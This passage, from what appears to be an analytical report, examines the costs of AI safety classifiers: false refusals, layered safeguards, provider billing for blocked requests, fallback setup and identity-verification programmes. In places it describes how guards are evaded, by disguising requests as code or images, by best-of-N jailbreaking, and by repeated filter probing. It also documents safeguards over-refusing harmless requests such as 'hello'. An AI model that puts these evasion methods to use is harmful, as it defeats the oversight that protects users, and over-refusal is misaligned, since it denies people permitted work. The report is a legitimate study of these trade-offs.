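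They applied this to WildGuard in front of two small open models, using harmful requests. When the attacker disguised a request as code or formal logic, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts out of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the request was in an image, the guard blocked nothing, because it reads only text, and its share fell to 0%. When the guard was given the undisguised request, as it is in some evaluations, its share rose to 99%, but a real guard would never receive that version.

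These percentages can't be applied directly to false refusals, because the prompts were harmful. But the study suggests that some blocks achieve nothing. With disguised text, the guard's 28 to 30 blocks reduced the number of successful attacks by only 9 to 20. Many of the other blocked prompts would presumably have failed anyway. An API customer who adds such a guard gets all of its false refusals but less added protection than the number of blocks implies.

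The text-only guards let through every harmless request in the image test, but they also let through every harmful image, so their lack of false refusals was worthless. Elsewhere in the study, the configuration that best resisted attacks on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

### How refusals add up across layers

Developers often run several safeguards together in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If safeguard i refuses a share fᵢ of legitimate requests and the safeguards make independent mistakes, the combined share is

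1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Two filters that each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests would together refuse 1.99% if their errors were independent, but only 1% if they refused exactly the same requests. Overlap means fewer wrongful refusals, but safeguards that make the same mistakes may also miss the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, a perplexity-style filter, two probes, a refusal reminder and a SmoothLLM-style vote over altered prompts. The attacks came from an automated search that had information about which safeguards were in use. To measure false refusals, they used 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones.

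| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. Adding the other six layers reduced successful attacks by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 398 of a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts.

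Testing each layer separately would not have predicted how many harmless prompts the full stack refused. At least one safeguard refused 60 of the 100 prompts when tested on its own, but the full stack refused 83. The formula for independent mistakes predicts 81%, but it counts the model's own 8% refusal rate seven times. Counting it once lowers the prediction to about 68%.

The extra refusals arose because some layers change what later ones receive. The reminder makes the model more cautious and the vote corrupts the prompt, so together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. Filters that only admit or block a text don't interact this way, so their combined refusal rate can't exceed the sum of their separate rates. A developer who uses only such filters can estimate the total from its parts, but one who also rewrites prompts or adds instructions has to test the assembled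 system.

Vicuna is old and weak, and the test prompts were hard, so a current product would not refuse 83% of its users. The study also shows that a filter's block rate on ordinary instructions poorly predicts how often the whole system will refuse the matched prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable filter to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but the system with just one of those probes refused 26% of the matched prompts.

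### Who gets refused

Anthropic's list of the work that Fable 5 and 5.1 pass to weaker Opus models shows that most of the burden falls on people working in security and biology. The list includes building exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), malware and other attack tools, as well as a large share of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic tells security users to "expect high fallback rates" and advises against using the two models for professional biology research. The other categories are a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers.

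In the AI-development category, a low average rate can hide a large effect on a few organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affects at least 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they are unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. At first, users would not have known when the safeguard was limiting the model's help, but Anthropic then made the fallbacks visible.

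Some people trigger the classifiers more often than is average for their profession. Mike Famulare studies disease at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his complaint that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of "essentially every session" on his account. In one session, he had typed only "hello!". Something in stored memory or a connected service may have triggered the classifiers, but the cause is unclear.

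Filters can also refuse requests from people in other fields because of the words their work requires. In June 2026, a developer was building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment on Microsoft's Azure service. A search for a gas-detection tube, which measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces, returned an error because the filter had flagged it as related to physical harm, with medium severity. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, suspects that a chemical term in the product's name triggered the filter. The developer asked how to adjust the filter or have it reviewed, and the page shows no answer.

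Trying again would probably not help, because every search for that tube contains the same name. Even if the filter's average error rate were tiny, the seller would still be unable to quote for one of its products. The buyer could order from someone else and may never learn that an AI filter was involved.

Improvements can also fail to reach the people who need them most. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from Anthropic, gives the same figure for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and adds that life-science research and development queries still go to Opus. A toxicologist may therefore hardly notice an update that greatly helps someone asking about a blood test.

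There was a similar change in cybersecurity in September. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. Testing whether an attacker could break into a system and looking for flaws in compiled programs still trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the November model, still warns that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models.

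Safeguards sometimes burden ordinary users. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it was meant to leave alone. Anthropic found that this exposed no unusual capability, since several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often when ordinary programmers were doing routine coding and debugging.

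### Putting a price on a false refusal

The cost of a false refusal to the user depends on what they do next. It can be written as

C = T + pD + qH + rV.

T is the value of the time the user spends noticing the refusal and retrying. With probability p, the user accepts a weaker answer, worth D less. With probability q, they do the work by hand, at an extra cost of H. With probability r, they give up on a task worth V.

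In an example with invented numbers, a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour spends three minutes, or $3, dealing with a wrongly refused request. There is an 80% chance that a fallback answer worth $1 less will do, a 15% chance that the programmer has to do half an hour of manual work, and a 5% chance that they abandon a task worth $50. The expected cost is $3 + $0.80 + $4.50 + $2.50, or $10.80.

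The lab may also lose business when it wrongly refuses a request. If one such refusal in 200 drives away a customer who would have brought in $400 of profit, each refusal costs the lab $2 on average. Much of that is a gain for a rival, so the full $2 shouldn't be added to the user's loss. It matters mainly as an incentive for the lab to avoid these mistakes, and it is much smaller than the $10.80 that each one costs users.

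Labs lose some business when their models wrongly refuse requests. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. The engineer who switched from Claude to GLM in the middle of a security fix is another example. Neither case shows how many customers leave.

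At $10.80 each, the 5,000 daily refusals in the earlier example cost users $54,000 a day. That is $568 for each attack stopped, or about half a cent for each of the 10 million requests. At a false refusal rate of 0.38%, the cost rises to about $4,300 per attack stopped and four cents per request.

The average of half a cent is correct, but it can be far from what most of the people involved actually pay. Suppose half of the 5,000 refusals fall on 500 security analysts. Each analyst then has five a day, costing $54, or $13,500 over a working year of 250 days, while almost everyone else pays close to nothing. The usual argument for not worrying about a low average rate, that half a cent is negligible, doesn't account for this difference.

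Each refusal is also likely to cost the analysts more. During a live attack, ten minutes of extra manual work may cost far more than ten minutes of an analyst's wages. Cisco Talos doesn't measure how often refusals cause such delays, but it advises security teams to track their own refusal rates. That is good advice, because teams can't work out their own rates from the lab's average.

Frequent refusals also change users' behaviour. Someone refused once a year will probably retry, but someone refused five times a day may stop using the model for that work. The lab's refusal rate then falls because those requests are no longer made, even though the user is worse off. A falling rate is therefore good news only if the people who used to be refused are still asking.

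Anthropic partly avoided this problem when it tested Fable 5.1 on defensive security work. It sampled conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose users had not already been put off by Fable's classifiers. A language model then selected the purely defensive conversations. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. The sample would still miss users whom the Opus safeguards had driven away.

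### When a weaker answer is good enough

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and Vals AI's results support this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. The score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Falling back to Opus therefore recovered at least 37 percentage points, and the combined system still ranked second.

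Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9% when refusals counted as failures. Someone looking only at the index would miss that refusals had made the model almost useless on the science questions without fallback.

Both models may be able to answer a graduate-level exam question, but the weaker one falls further behind on some other work. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, found flaws in open-source software in 79% of trials, the same as Opus 5. But it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5. Falling back to Opus 5 would matter little to someone who only wanted to find flaws, but it could matter a lot to a penetration tester, whom a client pays to prove that a flaw is dangerous. In practice the tester would do worse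 than these figures suggest, because Fable 5.1 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, which has safeguards of its own.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards thus appear to have lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points, but it still did better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

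Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so users' real choice was between using Opus all the time and using it 5% of the time. Anthropic says it started with very broad biology safeguards because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a convincing defence of the launch for most users, but it is weaker for API customers who have not configured fallback, because their users get no answer when a request is refused.

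The argument also depends on what one compares the fallback with. A virologist whose every request goes to Opus is no worse off than before Fable existed, apart from the extra wait. But if Anthropic admits a competing laboratory to its verification programme, that laboratory gets the stronger model, and the virologist can fall behind even though the answers from Opus are as good as before.

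## Who is billed for screening and for blocked requests

When Fable 5 refuses a virologist's request and Opus answers it instead, Anthropic now charges Fable's price for the refused request and Opus's price for the answer. Before September 2026, the refused request was free if the classifier stopped it before the model wrote anything. Other providers' charges range from nothing to a fixed fee many times the price of a short prompt.

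### What each provider charges

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers were deliberately broad. Asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic didn't charge for blocks that were such obvious mistakes. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that customers paid nothing for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output, and that this applied to all of the company's production models.

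Since September, Anthropic has charged the normal input price for requests blocked in three categories: biology, the development of frontier AI models, and "reasoning extraction" (getting the model to write out its internal reasoning). The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. Blocks for cybersecurity, for other areas of the usage policy and for unnamed reasons are still free. If a classifier blocks a request after the model has begun to answer, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. Anthropic applies the same rules in its own apps.

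Frontier-model developers may be better off now than when Fable 5 launched. Fortune (2026) reported that the model originally gave them weakened answers without notice, and they presumably paid full price. Now they pay only for the input and know they need to look elsewhere.

Under its *Pricing*, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, charges customers a fixed $0.05 for each violation its system catches before generation. This fee applies to the Responses API, one of the interfaces that other companies' software can use to call Grok. If the model has already generated an answer, the customer pays for it as usual.

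AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails that customers can put around a model of their choice. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes separate charges for the check and the model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. If it blocks the answer instead, the customer pays for the checks on both the prompt and the answer, and for the blocked answer itself. AWS charges for the check whether or not the filter blocks the prompt, so it gains nothing from a false alarm on a prompt and loses the fee for the model.

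Google charges customers only for requests that return status code 200, which tells a program that its request succeeded, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. But a blocked request doesn't always return an error. Anthropic, for example, sends code 200 with its blocks, so customers would pay for each of them under Google's rule.

According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service*, customers paid whenever the service had done any processing, even if a content filter then returned an error. Microsoft still used that wording in April 2026 but had changed it by May. Under the new text, the status code doesn't determine whether a request is billed. Charges depend on whether "billable processing occurred" and on how the particular meter works, and Microsoft tells customers to treat the invoice as the source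 of truth. Microsoft may still bill the same way, but customers can no longer work out in advance what a blocked request will cost. The developer whose search for a gas-detection tube triggered an Azure filter in June would have had to check the bill to learn whether the failed search cost anything.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the delays, errors, warning emails and bans that can follow suspicious requests. Its *Cybersecurity checks* and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* add more on errors, withheld answers and appeals. None of the three has a billing rule for blocked requests. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, one user of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained of losing several credits to requests that were blocked almost immediately. The user suspected a billing bug, and a single complaint can't establish OpenAI's policy.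 The image-model company Black Forest Labs does not charge for moderated requests (*Why is my prompt getting moderated?*).

| Provider | Block before any output | Block after output has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology, frontier-model development, reasoning extraction | Normal input price | Input and the output so far |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity and all other categories | Free | Input and the output so far |
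| SpaceXAI | $0.05 | Normal price |
| AWS | The check only | Both checks and the model |
| Google Cloud | Free unless the request returns code 200 | Same rule |
| Microsoft | Depends on the processing and the meter | Same rule |
| OpenAI | No rule in its safety guides | No rule in its safety guides |

### Token prices and flat fees

Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, so a 2,000-token prompt costs $0.004. SpaceXAI's $0.05 fee is 12.5 times that. The difference shrinks for longer prompts, and at 25,000 tokens the fee equals the input price. A flat fee is therefore hardest on people who send short questions, although their requests use the least computation.

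The table compares SpaceXAI's fee with an Anthropic-style input charge, using 2,000-token prompts and the same $2 price for both. It assumes that the fee replaces the input charge, which SpaceXAI does not state explicitly.

| Customer | Blocks | Charged at the input price | Charged at $0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, 1,000 requests, 0.05% wrongly refused | 0.5 on average | $0.002 | $0.025 |
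| Specialist, 1,000 requests, 30% wrongly refused | 300 | $1.20 | $15 |
| Someone probing the filter | 10,000 | $40 | $500 |

The ordinary user spends $4 on input, so the expected 2.5 cents in fees is negligible. The specialist's fees are almost four times the input price of all 1,000 requests. But both charges are small next to the cost of the refusals. In the earlier example, a programmer whose request was wrongly refused lost $10.80 in time and abandoned work, about 200 times the flat fee.

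### Refusals that the model writes itself

Providers normally charge for a refusal that the model writes, as they do for any other answer. A provider can therefore shift the cost of refusing to its customers, without changing its prices, by having the model decline requests that a filter used to block.

In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts before the model ran and used no tokens. The developer alleges that with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt, and the model then generates reasoning and a refusal. According to the post, the customer pays for all three. The developer wants Google to bring back the free blocks, stop billing for these refusals or at least show customers the added text.

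At Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token prompt followed by 500 tokens of thinking and refusal costs one cent. The post is a single developer's account and gives no evidence for the hidden instruction. The charge, however, is expected under Google Cloud's rule, because a written refusal is a successful response.

Customers might still benefit from paying for such refusals. A large model that reads the whole request may judge it better than a filter would, and it can explain itself or help with the harmless part. At $10.80 per false refusal, avoiding one would cover the price of more than a thousand one-cent refusals. The developer's complaint about transparency is harder to answer, because customers can't work out what refusals cost if they can't tell safety refusals from other answers.

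A filter that runs after the model has answered can be worse than either approach. A user of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, says in *Content blocked bug* that the model may finish an answer before a filter hides it. The tokens still count, and users often regenerate the answer several times, hoping to get past a false alarm. If the third attempt succeeds, they have used the tokens for three answers to get one. Another developer found no explicit answer in the documentation about whether Google bills for video requests that its filters block, and asked Google in *Veo 3.1 Fast*.

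### What a separate filter costs

An API customer may also want its own filter, for instance to apply stricter rules than the lab does or to catch prompt injection. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its two main text filters, one for harmful content and one for topics the customer has banned, to $0.15 per 1,000 "text units" (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024)). The cuts were 80% and 85%, so the old prices were $0.75 and $1.00.

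Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and answers for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of private data. It works with other companies' models as well as Google's. The first 2 million tokens a month are free, and each additional million costs $0.10.

Suppose a customer screens a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. At Grok 4.7's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the model call costs $0.007, excluding screening. The AWS figures below assume that a text unit is 1,000 characters and a token is about four characters.

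| Filter | Price per exchange | Share of the model's price |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, harmful content only | $0.0015 | 21% |
| Bedrock Guardrails, harmful content and banned topics | $0.0030 | 43% |
| Model Armor, after the free allowance | $0.00025 | 4% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Free | 0% |

At the prices AWS charged before the cut, its two filters would have cost $0.0175, two and a half times as much as the model. Few customers would pay that to screen every message. Anthropic's own classifiers add roughly 1% to computation, while even the cheapest paid filter in the table adds a larger percentage to the price of using the model. The comparison is rough because the filter's price includes profit. But much of the difference probably comes from the probe, which outside customers can't use on a closed model.

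Microsoft measures usage in "text records" of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so a text of 7,500 characters uses eight records (Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*). The free tier allows 5,000 records a month, or about 500 exchanges like the one above. When a customer reaches the limit, the service stops, and the customer's software has to either send text through unchecked or stop answering. Someone should decide which in advance.

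OpenAI's moderation model is free but rate-limited. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) attributes the free access to a long-standing commitment to making the AI ecosystem safer. OpenAI also benefits directly, since customers who screen their own traffic leave it less to deal with. The filter's categories include violence, self-harm, hate, sexual material and advice on illicit acts, but not prompt injection, so a company worried about hidden instructions in web pages or CVs will need another filter.

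A free filter can also lead to other charges. Customers can request moderation scores along with an answer, but OpenAI notes that the model "still generates normally", so a customer who discards a flagged answer still pays for it. Sending the prompt to the moderation model first avoids this but makes the user wait longer. With streamed answers, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so the customer must either hold back the whole answer or show unchecked text.

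Filters also need upkeep. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. AWS updates its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them. The customer pays its own staff to do that testing, a cost that no provider includes in its price list.

### Setting up a fallback

The simplest fallback on Anthropic's API now takes one extra setting and a header. When a classifier blocks a request, the API retries it on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. Customers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. This is useful for a company that has tested its product on one version of Opus and doesn't want Anthropic to choose another.

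Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or use the small Haiku 5.5 can't use the simple version and have to run the retry from their own software. Customers who submit work in large batches can't use it either, so they must find the refused items, which the system reports as "succeeded", and resend them. The reasoning-extraction category has no recommended fallback, so the default setting leaves those refusals in place.

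Caching adds a less obvious cost. A prompt cache stores a model's processing of text it has already read, so that a long conversation doesn't cost full price at every turn. Reading from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price, but writing to it costs 125%, or 200% if the cache has to last an hour. Each model has its own cache, so switching models means writing the conversation to a new one. Suppose a programmer is 100,000 tokens into a conversation with Fable when a classifier blocks a request, and the fallback model charges $2 per million input tokens. Writing the conversation to the fallback model's cache costs $0.25. Reading it would have cost $0.02 if the programmer had been using that model all along.

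Anthropic refunds the difference of $0.23 through a "fallback credit". Its automatic retries claim the credit for the customer, except after a block on Haiku 5.5, which carries no credit. Developers who write their own retry code must claim it themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each refusal comes with a voucher, called a token, that expires after five minutes. The retry must repeat the original prompt exactly, and even a small difference in the technical headers can make the API reject it with an error that looks like a problem in the prompt. If the model had already run a web search or another of Anthropic's tools, the voucher can't be redeemed under certain settings, so the customer loses the credit and pays for the tools again when retrying.

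Each attempt counts against the rate limit of the model that ran it, even if the attempt is free. If the fallback model has reached its limit, the API returns the original refusal, so Anthropic advises customers to leave enough room in that model's limit for the refusals they expect.

The capacity a customer needs on the fallback model can be hard to predict. A security company might send Fable 1,000 requests a minute, of which the classifiers normally block 5%, so it needs capacity for 50 requests a minute on Opus. During an attack on one of its clients, its analysts paste in malware and exploit code, and blocks rise to 50%. The company then needs capacity for 500 requests a minute. Without it, 450 requests a minute get no answer when the analysts are busiest. It may need still more, because once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later turns straight to the fallback model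 for about an hour.

This routing saves money in the billed categories. Without it, a biologist whose conversation keeps triggering the classifier would pay for both a refusal and an answer at every turn. Anthropic does not guarantee the routing, so a customer's software has to handle another refusal at any point in the conversation.

Unlike most of the costs in this section, the cost of setting up and testing a fallback hardly depends on the number of requests. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends three days on it, or $1,440, and each false refusal that falls back successfully saves an end user $5. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a product with a million requests a month has 500 false refusals, so the fallback saves users $2,500 a month and the savings match the setup cost in under three weeks. For a product with 10,000 requests a month, which has five false refusals, this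 takes nearly five years. The savings go to the end users, so the company that pays the engineer benefits only if users would otherwise complain or leave. Small products are therefore the most likely to go without a tested fallback.

### The argument for charging

The usual argument for charging is that it discourages people from probing a filter until they find a gap. It depends on four premises:

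1. Finding a way past a good filter takes many attempts, and most of them fail.
2. If failed attempts are free, they cost the attacker little except time.
3. Legitimate users rarely trigger the filter, so a charge for each block costs them little.
4. The people who do the probing pay the charges.

There is good evidence that attackers need many attempts. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 against its newest classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. SpaceXAI's flat fee would have come to $9,900 if the classifiers had blocked every attempt, and an input charge of $0.004 per attempt would have come to $792. Anthropic was offering rewards of up to $35,000, so neither sum would have deterred a confident professional. The flat fee would probably discourage a hobbyist, but the input charge might discourage only people running very large automated searches.

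Even if a provider doesn't charge for blocked requests, attackers risk losing their accounts. OpenAI sends an organisation a warning email if its requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off access. For someone who depends on the account, that is a stronger deterrent than a few cents per block. But a fee works from the first attempt, and nobody has to decide that a customer is an attacker.

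The premise about legitimate users is true of most individuals, but it is misleading about who would pay most of the charge. In the earlier example, the lab's classifier stopped 95 attacks a day and wrongly blocked 5,000 legitimate requests. At $0.05 per block, attackers would pay $4.75 a day and legitimate users would pay $250, about 98% of the total. Large-scale probing would change that proportion, since one person with 10,000 blocks a day would pay twice as much as all the legitimate users together. A charge therefore makes more sense against bulk probing than against occasional misuse.

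The premise that probers pay is the weakest, because providers bill the account owner, who may be someone else. If a user trying to jailbreak a company's Grok-based chatbot triggers 10,000 blocks, the company owes $500. In a prompt injection attack, the victim pays. An attacker using a stolen account doesn't pay either, and large operations can spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one proxy network (a service that resells access to Claude) with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

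Charging the chatbot company might still reduce probing, because it gives the company a reason to watch its own users. The company could screen prompts with Model Armor before sending them to Grok, at $0.0002 per 2,000-token prompt. If the filter caught exactly the prompts that would have triggered the fee, it would save the company money once those made up more than one prompt in 250. In effect, SpaceXAI would have moved some of the work of policing users to its customer. The customer's legitimate users would then face two filters, either of which could block them by mistake.

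### Does charging make providers careless?

A provider that charges for blocked requests also earns money from false refusals, which might weaken its reason to fix them, though the amounts are small. The lab in the example makes 5,000 false refusals a day. It earns nothing from them if blocks are free, $20 if it charges the input price, and $250 if it charges a flat fee of $0.05 per block. If each false refusal also loses it $2 in business, as in the earlier example, it loses $10,000 a day, and even the flat fee would offset only 2.5% of that.

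The $2 figure was invented, and it would be much lower for customers who can't easily leave. Income from blocks would then influence the provider more, so the objection is strongest when the provider charges a flat fee to customers with no good alternative.

AWS's arrangement avoids most of this problem because the price of the check is the same whether or not the filter blocks the prompt. But it does little to deter probing. AWS doesn't charge for the model when the filter blocks a prompt, so a blocked attempt costs the attacker less than a successful one.

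### Charging only where mistakes are rare

Anthropic's rule partly addresses these objections. The company charges for blocks only in categories with few false positives, so most people blocked by mistake don't pay, including many programmers who set off the cybersecurity filter. The rule could also give Anthropic a reason to make its cybersecurity classifier more accurate, since it can't charge for those blocks until it does. This fits what happened in biology, where Anthropic cut fallbacks by about 85% in August and began charging for blocks in September.

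But Anthropic measures the error rates itself, and it publishes neither the rate for each category nor the level at which it starts to charge. Even with a low error rate, most of the people who pay could be legitimate users. If the classifier in the earlier example wrongly blocked only 0.01% of legitimate requests, or about 1,000 a day, the senders of those requests would still pay 91% of the charges.

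The rule is hardest to defend in biology, because Anthropic doesn't count the dual-use research it deliberately blocks as false positives. The classifier can have a very low false-positive rate and still repeatedly refuse a toxicologist's legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges that "beneficial life sciences work" can trigger the category, but it charges for those blocks anyway. The share of blocked requests that came from people with legitimate purposes would be a fairer test, but it is much harder to measure.

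Charging for requests blocked as reasoning extraction is easier to justify, because people who copy a model by training on its answers need a great many of them. But ordinary software can also trigger these refusals. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes. The wording may be in a template that the developer wrote months ago. If an overnight job sends 100,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each and the classifier blocks them all, the developer owes $400 at $2 per million tokens and gets no answers. Changing the template fixes the problem, but the developer has to notice the refusals first.

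A free monthly allowance would deal with many of these cases better than a choice of categories. If the first 20 blocks on each account were free each month and later ones cost $0.05, almost no ordinary user would pay, but someone who triggered 10,000 blocks from one account would owe $499. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts, however, would get 400,000 free blocks a month, so the allowance would work only if the provider could tell which accounts belonged to the same people.

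## Identity checks and data retention as the price of fewer refusals

A provider that knows who its users are can also refuse fewer of them. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, and no filter can tell them apart from the request alone. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let people apply for looser filters by proving who they are and what they do. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into a block from Claude in the morning and had Anthropic's approval for the same work by the afternoon.

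Without such a programme, everyone loses time whenever they trigger the filter. With one, the burden on approved applicants is mainly paperwork and reduced privacy instead, while people who can't or won't apply keep losing time as before.

### Exemptions for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
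|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

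The programme covers recent Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. Mythos was much harder to get under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier access scheme. Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners and was adding about 150 more organisations in June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An independent researcher with a paid personal plan can now apply to the new programme.

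That researcher needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and document the company's security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate. The team must also provide evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Background checks and company-controlled devices are compulsory.

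Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still trigger refusals after approval, and the biology filters don't change. Approval also covers only an organisation's own security work. A company that does such work for clients needs a separate approval for each service, which takes about a week. It can't yet get approval for a product in which customers write their own prompts, so those customers still get false refusals even when the company's own staff are exempt.

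To join Daybreak, OpenAI's programme, individuals need a paid plan and a security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They also go through a government ID check and "know your customer" screening like a bank's, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

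The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models. Users need Daybreak Red to reduce refusals on Astra, and the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. After OpenAI found a fault in its verification system, it withdrew access from the affected Blue users and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### Fewer routes for biologists

In August, Anthropic offered free Claude plans to 10,000 scientists, but biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus for their professional work. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By September, this had become an invitation-only trial called the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

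OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and requires proof of identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must have controls against misuse by its own staff and report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the access credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim over that use. A university's lawyers may find that clause harder to accept than the rest of the form, because nobody can predict what it might cost.

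Selected institutions that already have service agreements can use a separate route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which promises more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks answers connected with weapons. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations with business contracts. Its academic plan, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, is open only to laboratories at US universities.

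### Why monitoring needs stored data

Many businesses buy AI services under zero data retention, which means the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing them. Filters still work because they can score each request as it arrives, but some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits slight variations of the same prompt, often hundreds of them, to see whether any gets through.

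A provider that discards past requests loses evidence that could help identify attackers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a request from an attacker is twice as likely to be borderline as a request from anyone else. One borderline request raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker to only about 2 in 10,000. If each request were independent evidence, 20 from the same account would multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, to over 100 to 1.

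In practice, the requests are not independent. A toxicologist sends borderline requests all day, so the same sum would also mark that account as an attacker's. Stored data is therefore most useful when the provider also knows the customer's occupation, which is one reason to combine retention with identity checks.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of reviewers can, for example when an automated system flags something. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. The rule didn't change consumer plans, which already had retention. It mainly affected businesses with zero retention, including those that never triggered a filter.

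Security teams had faced this conflict earlier, when Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with zero data retention from the verification programme. The engineer at ./techtipsy who switched to GLM objected to the wait, the passport check and the loss of any retention exemption. Most members must still accept retention, but an organisation that Anthropic has exempted for Fable or Mythos can now keep zero retention for its internal security work.

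### Keeping the data in the customer's cloud

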